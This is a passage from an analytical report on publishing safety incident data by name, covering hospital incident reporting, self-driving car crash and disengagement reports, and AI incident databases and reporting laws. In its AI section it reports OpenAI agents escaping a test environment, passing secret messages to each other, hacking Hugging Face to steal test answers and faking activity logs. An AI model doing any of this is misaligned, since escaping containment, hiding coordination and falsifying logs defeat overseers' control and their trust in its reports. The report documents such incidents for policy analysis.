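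Most of the difference probably comes from definitions. Pennsylvania has the longest list of reportable events in the country and asks hospitals to include events that harmed nobody. A fairer comparison would use what its law calls a "serious event", which is one that causes death, or that compromises a patient's safety and causes an unexpected injury needing further care (Consumer Reports, *State-by-State Adverse Event Reporting Specifics*, 2003). Even that definition is much broader than a fixed list of 29 events. Confidentiality may well have encouraged Pennsylvania's hospitals to report near misses, but the totals cannot show by how much.

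A large confidential system is still useful when reporting is incomplete. Pennsylvania's analysts can find many examples of the same mistake at different hospitals and publish advice on preventing it. New York, which in 2003 also withheld hospitals' names from its incident summaries, used its reports of operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body to write precautions for surgeons. Reported cases then fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, the drop could be due to chance or less complete reporting, but the state could write the precautions without knowing how many such operations had gone unreported.

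### A million reports a year in England

England's hospitals show that reporting can grow enormously while anyone can look up the figures for each hospital. The health service set up a national database, the National Reporting and Learning System, in 2003 and encouraged all staff to report anything that had harmed a patient or could have done. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005. By 2013 they were filing about 1.09 million a year, according to Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*

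This makes it hard to argue that publishing hospital figures must suppress reporting, but it does not show that publication was harmless. The database started with almost no reports, and the number would have multiplied anyway as more hospitals joined and staff learned to use it. Of the nearly 5.9 million reports filed over the decade, 70.3% described events that did no harm, and only 0.9% described severe harm or death. A hospital risks little by reporting that a pharmacist caught a wrong prescription in time. Growth in such reports could hide a decline in the ones a hospital would rather not file.

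Howell's team tested whether the number of incident reports per 100 admissions indicated how safe a hospital was. They compared it with each hospital's mortality, adjusted for how ill its patients were, and found a correlation of −0.01, where zero means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Teaching status, staffing and patient satisfaction did not predict the overall reporting rate either.

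The reporting rate did vary with what staff thought of their hospital:

| What staff said in the national survey | Correlation with the reporting rate |
|---|---|
| The hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| It tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| It tells staff what changed as a result | 0.20 |
| It treats reports confidentially | 0.17 |
| It punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |
| They had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 |
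| They had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 (could be chance) |

All of these relationships are weak, so attitudes explain only a small part of why some hospitals report more than others. Still, the last two rows show that hospitals filed more reports where more staff said they had reported something, but not detectably more where more staff said they had seen something. This is roughly what one would expect if the reporting rate were a better measure of willingness to report than of harm.

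In the survey, confidentiality meant how staff said their own hospital handled their reports. A nurse deciding whether to report a mistake is more likely to worry about the ward manager than about a national website. Naming the hospital may not affect that nurse unless embarrassed managers start looking for someone to blame. The negative correlation between punishment and reporting suggests that reports would then fall. A survey taken at one time cannot establish this, since hospitals that receive many reports also have more to tell their staff about.

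The results of Howell and colleagues do not really support their conclusion that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, which would have reassured Weissman's executives. The link between claims and the overall reporting rate could easily be due to chance. Hospitals with more claims per bed also reported more harm, perhaps because staff document an injury more carefully when they expect the patient to sue.

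The paper's main advice, that regulators should not judge a hospital's safety by its reporting rate, is sounder. It cites an earlier comparison of incident reports with patients' notes at one hospital, where the reporting system had picked up only about 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

### Ranking hospitals on openness

Three months after that paper came out, the government ranked hospitals partly on their incident reporting. Hansard's *NHS Learning Culture* (2016) records ministers telling Parliament that they wanted "a learning rather than a blame culture". They chose to reward hospitals where staff felt able to speak up, not to shame those with the most incidents. The Department of Health's *Learning from mistakes league* (2016) sorted 230 entries, almost all of them separate NHS trusts, into four categories.

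The score came mainly from the 2015 staff survey. It used the percentage of staff who felt able to contribute to improvements, a mark out of five for how fairly and effectively the trust handled reports of errors, and a second mark out of five for how confident staff felt about reporting unsafe care. Analysts divided the percentage by 20 to put it on the same five-point scale, then averaged the three figures.

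Red flags mattered more than the average. A trust could receive one for a poor result on each of those measures, one for bullying by colleagues, and one for its record in the national incident database. Lampard Inquiry's *Staff survey data taken from the 2015 NHS staff survey* (2025), part of the evidence for a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex, sets out the rules:

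| Category | Rule | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding | No red flags, and in the top fifth on all three survey measures | 18 |
| Good | No red flags | 102 |
| Significant concerns | One or two red flags | 78 |
| Poor reporting culture | Three or more red flags | 32 |

The table ranked trusts by category first and then by average score, which produced odd results. The Tavistock and Portman, the mental health trust whose position later moved up and down in the 2025 league tables, had the highest average in England, 4.00, but came 121st, under "significant concerns", because of a single red flag for incident reporting. More than a dozen trusts were in that category because of that flag alone. Some community trusts had no mark for incident reporting, so it could not lower their rank. The trusts ranked from 19th to 120th all scored between 3.83 and 3.56, a range of about a quarter of a point.

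The league at least reversed the usual incentive, since a trust could not improve its rank by frightening staff into silence. But a manager who wants to look open can ask for more reports of trivial events, which are easy to admit. In *Learning from mistakes*, Pascoe and McIntosh (2016) welcomed the league as a first step but expected reports to rise without hospitals learning more from them. They also worried that trusts competing for rank would stop sharing lessons with each other. Staff who know that their survey answers will appear in a league table may also start to answer with the table in mind, which would spoil a survey that had been useful partly because little depended on it.

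The Health Foundation's *184 and counting…* asked how the ranking was meant to make anyone safer, and whether the trusts at the bottom would change simply because a table existed. This was a fair question, since the survey results and incident figures behind the table had been public for years. NHS Providers, the trusts' association, did not see what a league table added either. Its *Learning and transparency must remain focus in new healthcare league tables* (2016) asked the government to avoid naming and shaming individual hospitals, as one would expect from the body that represents them.

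BBC News' *NHS trusts ranked on learning from mistakes* described the March 2016 ranking as the first annual league, but the Department of Health has posted only that edition and seems never to have produced another. Without a second year of rankings, there is no way to tell whether a low rank made a trust more open.

### Hospitals that look harder

Surveillance bias can make even a hospital that reports everything it finds look worse. Bilimoria and colleagues found that hospitals that scanned more surgical patients recorded more blood clots, though sicker patients could explain part of the difference.

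Having more patients with worrying symptoms is unlikely to explain all the extra scanning at some hospitals. Hospitals that scanned least recorded about 16 clots for every 100 scans, and those that scanned most recorded about eight. If the only difference had been the number of patients with worrying symptoms, both groups should have found clots in about the same share of scans. The lower yield suggests that the hospitals that scanned most were also scanning patients who worried them less, and they still found a clot in roughly one of every 16 additional scans.

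Some of those clots were probably small and would have cleared up without treatment, so more scanning is not always better care. But if a hospital cancelled scans to improve its published record, some of the patients who missed scans would have dangerous clots.

A regulator can avoid the problem by having its own reviewers search every hospital's records in the same way, as the federal inspectors did, but this is expensive. The 2018 sample covered 770 patients nationwide, and the 299 harms they suffered were spread over 179 hospitals. That is fewer than two each, too few to rate any one hospital. If a quarter of patients suffer harm, reviewers would need to read about 290 randomly chosen records per hospital to estimate its rate to within five percentage points. They would still depend on what doctors and nurses had written down, although staff have strong reasons to keep a patient's notes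 accurate, and those reasons do not apply to incident forms.

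## Self-driving car crashes and disengagements published by company

Hospital incident counts depend on staff noticing and reporting harm, but a self-driving car records its own crashes, so its operator should be much less likely to miss one. Self-driving cars are also the best existing example of regulators publishing AI systems' safety failures by company name. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required crash reports since 2021 and posts them by company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published how often human drivers took over from each company's software, until it dropped that measure in 2026.

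### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA's rule, the Standing General Order, covers self-driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. A self-driving system does all the driving, though sometimes only in certain places or with a human ready to take over. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road at all times. Only companies that NHTSA names in the order have to report. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), which NHTSA filed to extend the scheme.

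There was talk early in 2025 of repealing NHTSA's reporting requirements, but the agency eased them instead, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley. The amended version has applied since June 2025. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires reporting until April 2028. The agency received 14 comments on the scheme in 2026, many proposing changes, but left the order unchanged.

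A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. What the company must then do depends on the damage:

| Result of the crash | Self-driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
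| Other damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the company's car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report the following month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the company's car | No report | No report |

Without the order's 30-second window, crashes that happen just after the self-driving system shuts down would not count. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down.

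Companies must also report a crash if they learn of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if they have not verified it, so they can't avoid reporting by declining to investigate. NHTSA can seek fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Every month the agency posts files, which anyone can download, listing the company's name, the model of car, the month, the type of road and what the car hit. The files also include the company's description of the crash, unless the company has claimed it as confidential business information.

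Before the 2025 amendment, companies had to report every self-driving crash, however slight, and Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed. A drop in either count after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules rather than safer driving.

### Why some companies report more crashes

When NHTSA released its first figures in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems, and Honda was next with 90. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while many other manufacturers learned of a crash only if the owner told them and mentioned that the system had been on. Many readers still took the counts as a ranking of how dangerous the systems were.

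NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes because it knows about more of them. The same surveillance bias makes hospitals look worse when they scan more patients for clots.

This gives carmakers a reason not to improve their data links. A carmaker that did so would learn of more crashes and could fix their causes, but it would also look worse in public. The order does little to correct this incentive. It requires a company to report what it learns, but not to install equipment that would collect more data or to gather further details after its first report. The problem is much smaller for robotaxis, because their operators monitor them closely and usually know about a crash at once.

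Companies that collect crash data automatically can still report crashes late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after receiving many reports of crashes that had happened several months earlier. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### Counts without miles

Self-driving companies reported 927 crashes in the year to about June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. Since 2021, they had reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, 183 of them minor and seven serious. In its paperwork estimates, NHTSA expects far more reports, about 5,400 a year from self-driving systems and 3,700 from Level 2 systems, though it called the Level 2 figure a high estimate.

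NHTSA's order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far the cars travel. The agency therefore publishes crash counts without adjusting for either, and discloses this.

Ranking companies by their number of crashes can favor one with a higher crash rate. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025. All self-driving companies together have reported 1,352 crashes in the state since 2021. Even if every one of those had been Waymo's and had happened during those miles, its rate would have been 22 crashes per million miles. A hypothetical company with only four crashes in 160,000 miles would have a higher rate, 25 per million.

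The small company's rate would not be reliable either, because with only four crashes, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 64 crashes per million miles. Nobody could say which of the two companies was safer. Results for New York's small heart surgery programmes were uncertain for the same reason.

### What counted as a disengagement

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how many miles they had driven, a figure the federal counts lack. They also had to report how many times the car had "disengaged", meaning that the software stopped driving or a human took over. CollisionWeek (2021) reported that the state's DMV had suspended one company's testing permit for not submitting the annual report.

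These are the 2025 figures for three companies, as given by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*:

| Company | Disengagements | Test miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro | 244 | 157,561 | 646 |
| Waymo | 174 | 3,346,709 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | 20 | 1,213,646 | 60,682 |

Accounting for miles driven leaves the order unchanged here, but it widens the small gap between Nuro and Waymo to thirtyfold. In other years it would have changed the order. Nuro had 103 disengagements in 2024, fewer than Waymo had in 2025, but it drove only 2,044 miles per disengagement.

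Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure that Uber was sponsoring, presented the figures as evidence that Nuro's technology was not ready to carry Uber's passengers. The California DMV had explicitly warned against this use in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the announcement that came with the data, writing that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

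Companies decided for themselves which takeovers to report. The rule covered failures of the technology and cases in which safety required the driver to take control immediately. A test driver who braked early for a cyclist may have prevented a collision or may just have been cautious, and the company had to judge which. Google's first filing reported 341 disengagements, of which, according to Consumer Watchdog, Google attributed 272 to failures of the technology and 69 to drivers acting for safety. Google replayed such events in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. A company that reported only the takeovers it judged necessary from its own simulations would have had a much better record than one that also reported those made out of caution.

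Even the California DMV has not described its old disengagement reporting rule consistently. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 changes says the rule required companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's actual definition was narrower. Companies presumably interpreted the rule in different ways too.

Test routes also affected the figure. Suppose two companies use identical software that disengages once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in city centres, and each company drives 100,000 miles. A company that does 90% of its driving on motorways will have 29 disengagements, while one that does 90% in city centres will have 181. A company could therefore improve its record by moving to easier roads, much as a surgeon could by choosing easier patients, although it would learn more on the harder roads. Nuro's decline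 in 2025 could mean that its software got worse or that it had begun testing somewhere harder.

The reports also left out most of the driving that the public encountered, because companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service once they had a permit for it. The reports therefore excluded most of Waymo's California miles.

Companies complained about the measure for years, as the title of Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* suggests. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote in 2020 that it was a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. Companies with poor figures had an obvious reason to say so, but Waymo, whose figures were good, said much the same. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, raised the more serious objection that judging a company by its disengagements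 pressures its test drivers to wait before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. Nobody seems to have measured whether drivers did wait.

### California's new reports

The DMV abolished disengagement reports on 28 April 2026, saying that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". That is a harsh verdict on 12 years of data, though it came partly in response to commenters who wanted a less burdensome measure. Companies must now report several narrower things:

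- **System failures.** These are cases in which a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and stays there until a person drives it away, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking.** During testing, a car on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more brakes sharply enough to lose about 7 mph.
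- **Miles travelled.** This now includes commercial service as well as testing.
- **Collisions.** Every permit holder uses the federal format, and must go on doing so even if NHTSA withdraws its order.

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires monthly reporting starting 26 August and the first quarterly reports from commercial services by 30 September.

Immobilizations are the most useful addition. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine has not crashed, and with nobody at the wheel there may be no takeover to report, so the incident could go uncounted under both older schemes. The state had been learning about such cases from social media and the news. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (*Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles,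 NHTSA Says*, Claims Journal, 2026).

Companies can still game the new measures to some extent. A company must decide whether a malfunction caused a takeover, which is close to the judgement it made before. However, the last draft of the rules (California DMV, 2026) barred companies from omitting a failure because a simulation predicted no harm. A company could also lower its hard-braking count by programming its cars to brake more gently, even when they should brake hard. But any extra crashes this caused would appear in the collision reports.

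### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, filed a report under the federal order the next day. The report described the collision but not the dragging, and a follow-up report ten days after the crash also left out the dragging. The company also met state officials and showed them video. According to the California State Assembly's paper, the DMV acted on claims that Cruise had paused the video before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate reported that staff had meant to show the whole video but a bad internet connection interfered. It also found that more than 100 employees had known about the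 dragging before the meetings, and that staff had relied on the video to show it instead of mentioning it.

The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then obtained the full video and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The fines came later and were small for a company of that size:

| Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services | $112,500 |
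| NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, after Cruise admitted filing a false report | $500,000 |

Losing the permit cost far more. Cruise never got it back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024.

Publicity seems to have played a part in the omission. The law firm found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. They also had reason to fear the DMV, which had persuaded the company to halve its fleet in August after Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine. It is impossible to say how much each concern contributed, or whether Cruise would have been more open if NHTSA had kept crash reports confidential.

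The omission came to light because the crash badly injured a woman, brought emergency workers to the scene and was recorded on video that officials could demand. A company that gave a misleading account of a minor collision would be much less likely to be caught, and no published audit shows how often that happens.

### What the published data led to

NHTSA's own investigations are the clearest documented use of the crash reports. In October 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a Level 2 system despite its name, and cited four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust that had been reported under the order. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

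In other cases, the link to the order is weaker. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes an inquiry into a company that sells driver assistance equipment for existing cars. The order names comma.ai, but it may not have prompted the inquiry, because NHTSA also learns about crashes from other sources. NHTSA also investigated Cruise after complaints that its cars braked too hard and caused other drivers to hit them. It closed the case in August 2024, after Cruise had recalled its software. Pony.ai corrected its faulty code after the 2021 crash and recalled three vehicles.

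NHTSA could have opened the same investigations using confidential reports, so publication matters more for people outside the agency. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) used the federal filings to identify deaths that had not been publicly linked to Tesla's systems. Researchers have used California's data to study what goes wrong. One analysis found that 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the state between 2018 and 2022 were rear-end collisions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) sorted disengagements by cause, which is a better use of the data than ranking companies.

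Nobody has measured whether publication made the cars safer. The federal order took effect for all the named companies at once, which left no unnamed companies to compare them with, and the software was improving quickly anyway. Waymo and Zoox both drove further between disengagements in 2025 than in 2024, but any of better software, easier routes or a stricter definition of "disengagement" could explain that.

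Crash counts can mislead, and the obvious fix is to report crashes per mile, as Waymo now does. A 2025 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company covered 56.7 million driverless miles and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Waymo has a commercial interest in that result, but the crash data come from reports it must file with NHTSA. Outsiders can check those reports, and hiding crashes to improve the rate would be illegal.

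The federal order did not start this openness. Waymo released crash data for 6.1 million miles in Arizona in October 2020, eight months before NHTSA issued the order. The order may have encouraged Waymo to continue, since a company with many miles and a large raw crash count has good reason to publish its mileage too. It may also have made Waymo's figures easier to check.

A rate also depends on which miles a company counts. Of Waymo's 61.5 million California miles, 32.3 million were with passengers, so dividing the same crashes by passenger miles alone would nearly double the rate. Counting all miles is fairer to other road users, since empty cars can hit them too, but it would let a company lower its rate by sending empty cars around quiet streets at night. Comparisons with human drivers also have to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police never hear of about 60% of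 crashes that only damage property and nearly a third of those that injure someone, whereas robotaxi companies have to report quite minor bumps. Kusano's team adjusted for this difference, and the adjustment matters least in comparisons based on serious injuries.

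## What is published about AI incidents by developer

American regulators publish records of self-driving car crashes by company, but nothing comparable for chatbots, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) or other general-purpose AI. Anyone who wants to know how often a developer's systems have caused harm has to rely on collections of cases that researchers and officials assemble mostly from the news. Governments have recently begun to require developers to report a few very serious kinds of incident, but the public will not see which developers filed the reports.

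### Collections built from the news

The Responsible AI Collaborative maintains the best-known collection, the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the maintainers review every submission, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?* They group reports of the same event into one numbered incident, and the incident numbers have passed 1,600.

The database can list a company as the developer of the AI system, as its deployer (whoever put it to use), as both, or as a party that the incident harmed. The line between developer and deployer is not always clear. When a lawyer gave a court a set of cases that ChatGPT had invented, the editors listed OpenAI as the developer only. When victims' families alleged that ChatGPT had helped a man plan a shooting at Florida State University, they listed OpenAI as both developer and deployer. Someone was using ChatGPT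 in both incidents, so the difference seems to come from the editors' judgement.

A single incident can count against several companies. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all appear as developers in the entry on a Moscow-based network that published large amounts of propaganda online, which ten leading chatbots then repeated. Adding up the companies' totals would count that incident at least three times.

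The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses automated systems to track AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then picks out the events that involve AI and sorts them by country, industry, severity and type of harm. The monitor also includes hazards, events that could have led to harm but did not.

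Researchers at MIT run a third tracker, but it reclassifies cases from the AI Incident Database rather than gathering its own. If both rank the same company first, the second ranking is not independent evidence.

### Which developers are named most

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* ranks OpenAI first, with 14% of incidents since 2015, and Meta second, with 10%. These are shares of the incidents whose developer is among the ten most often reported. The developer is unknown in almost half of all incidents, and "Unknown" is probably one of the ten, because otherwise the other eight companies would have to average almost as many incidents as Meta.

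An older count gives a different order. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted the incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved each large technology company, at a time when the database held roughly 530:

| Company | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 48 |
| Tesla | 40 |
| OpenAI | 39 |
| Google | 33 |
| Amazon | 24 |

OpenAI later rose to the top of the incident counts as its product spread. According to MIT, incidents associated with the company increased dramatically in 2023, after it released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Many more people were using OpenAI's models that year and many more journalists were writing about them, which is a far simpler explanation for the increase than the models becoming more harmful, though that is also possible.

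Differences in user numbers and press coverage can make incident counts misleading, as an invented example shows. Developer A has 400 million users, and its systems seriously harm one in a million of them each year, or 400 people. Journalists report 10% of those cases, so A's count is 40. Developer B has 20 million users, and its systems seriously harm five in a million, or 100 people. B is less famous, so journalists report only 3% of its cases, and its count is three. The database would list about 13 times as many incidents for A, although B's users are five times as likely to be seriously harmed.

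Dividing by the number of users would correct for A's size but not for its fame. It would also require usage figures that developers don't have to publish, just as carmakers don't have to tell the federal regulator how far their cars travel.

Incidents that each count once in the database can receive very different amounts of coverage. The database has collected 46 reports about the Florida State University shooting and 44 about a school shooting in British Columbia whose suspect had described gun violence to ChatGPT. It has only four about OpenAI models breaking out of a test environment and hacking another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, though the editors may not have added every report.

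What counts as one incident also varies widely. One entry covers "large-scale mental health crises" allegedly associated with ChatGPT, and another covers students everywhere who used AI to write their assignments. But the database has separate entries for two lawyers who relied on invented cases. A developer's total therefore depends partly on whether journalists wrote about its problems one at a time or as a trend.

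Many entries are allegations. OpenAI denied responsibility for the Florida shooting, but the entry counts toward its total whether or not the allegation is true. The shooting took place in April 2025, but the claims about ChatGPT came in 2026. Its incident number is higher than that of the British Columbia shooting of February 2026, which suggests it was added later. A lawsuit can therefore add to a developer's count for an earlier year, and a fall in the latest year's count may only mean that lawsuits have not yet been filed.

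Criminals' tools are often harder to identify than the platforms where they use them. If someone makes a fake video with an unknown program and spreads a scam on Facebook, journalists can identify Meta's role but not the program's developer. This probably inflates Meta's total and helps explain why so many developers are unknown. Developers are also less likely to be counted if their output carries no identifying mark.

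News coverage also shifts for reasons unrelated to harm. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes, such as child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some shares grew, some shrank, and some rose only temporarily. A theme's share can fall even as its incidents become more common, if coverage of another subject grows faster.

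These collections are still useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but much less useful for ranking developers, because companies whose systems are the most widely used, closely watched and easily traced will tend to rank worst.

### What California requires

Laws that require developers to report incidents could in principle provide better figures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first such state law for frontier models, meaning the models that take the most computing power to train. It covers "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois have adopted much the same definition, according to KPMG. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives four kinds:

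- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
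- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Few cases in the public databases come close to this. A chatbot that invents court cases, helps a student cheat or encourages a user to harm themselves would not normally fit any of the four.

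SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report to the Office must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can also file reports.

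The law exempts these reports from California's public records act, so the public will not see them in their original form. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. CalMatters (2025) noted that readers would not learn which models were responsible. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first edition as due on 1 January 2027.

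Leaving out developers' names may not keep them anonymous. Only a few companies train models of this size, so a description of an unusual incident could be enough to identify one of them. The office could prevent that by publishing little more than the total number of incidents, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.

### An incident that California did not count

The hack of Hugging Face was an early test of the law. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents found a software flaw that got them onto the internet. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to steal the test answers, and they faked parts of their activity logs.

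In August a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The clause on deception is more debatable, because faking logs looks like deceiving the developer, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to provoke deception. But the state could reasonably conclude that the episode had not shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

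The public learned of the hack because OpenAI disclosed it and let outside researchers investigate. The researchers could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular the month before. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had entered other organizations' computers without permission. Then Reuters linked OpenAI to a hijacked German website, an incident from May that OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover these other incidents either.

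These companies published incidents under their own names when the law did not require it. But after the Hugging Face story came out, OpenAI faced a state investigation, and members of Congress demanded its records. The German case also suggests that voluntary disclosure left gaps. One lawmaker said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An empty state report in January could mean that no serious incident had occurred, that developers had failed to report one, or that the definition was too narrow.

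The law may change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked California for a stricter version (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor ordered new safety rules, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a review of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A broader definition would help, but the yearly report would still not name developers.

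### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. This gives a company less room than California's rule does to delay deciding what it has discovered. According to IRMI, a large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. New York's reports are also exempt from public records requests, and its first yearly summary, again without names, is due in January 2028.

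Even so, New York is the more likely of the two states to expand what it publishes without a new law. Its Department of Financial Services, which will run the scheme, may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Those requirements probably could not include naming developers, because the act calls for anonymized information.

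Illinois signed a similar law in July 2026 that also takes effect in January. Forkast reports that it sets the same deadlines as New York's law, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Auditors could in principle check whether a developer had left incidents out of its reports. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to check this.

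The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death linked to a chatbot could qualify if the developer's model contributed to it.

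Since August 2025, European rules have required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face would fall under the European rules more easily than under California's.

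The act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public information |
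|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services (police or another authority in the 24-hour cases) | Yearly summary without names, from January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Department of Financial Services (police or another authority in the 24-hour cases) | Yearly summary without names, from January 2028 |
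| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish incidents by developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure | National authorities | No duty to publish incidents by developer |

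The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier models. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts follow the same general approach as the three state laws, which centres on published safety frameworks. These frameworks describe how a developer plans to manage risk but don't show how often its plans have failed.

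A future federal reporting rule could also leave the states with less information. California may let developers comply with SB 53 by following an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule doesn't require them to send reports to the state. New York allows the same but requires developers to send the state copies of their reports.

### How developers responded to scores for openness

There are no official counts of AI incidents for named developers, so no one can yet study how developers react to them. The nearest evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in October 2023. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company discloses, including information on training data, computing power, safety tests and how people use its models.

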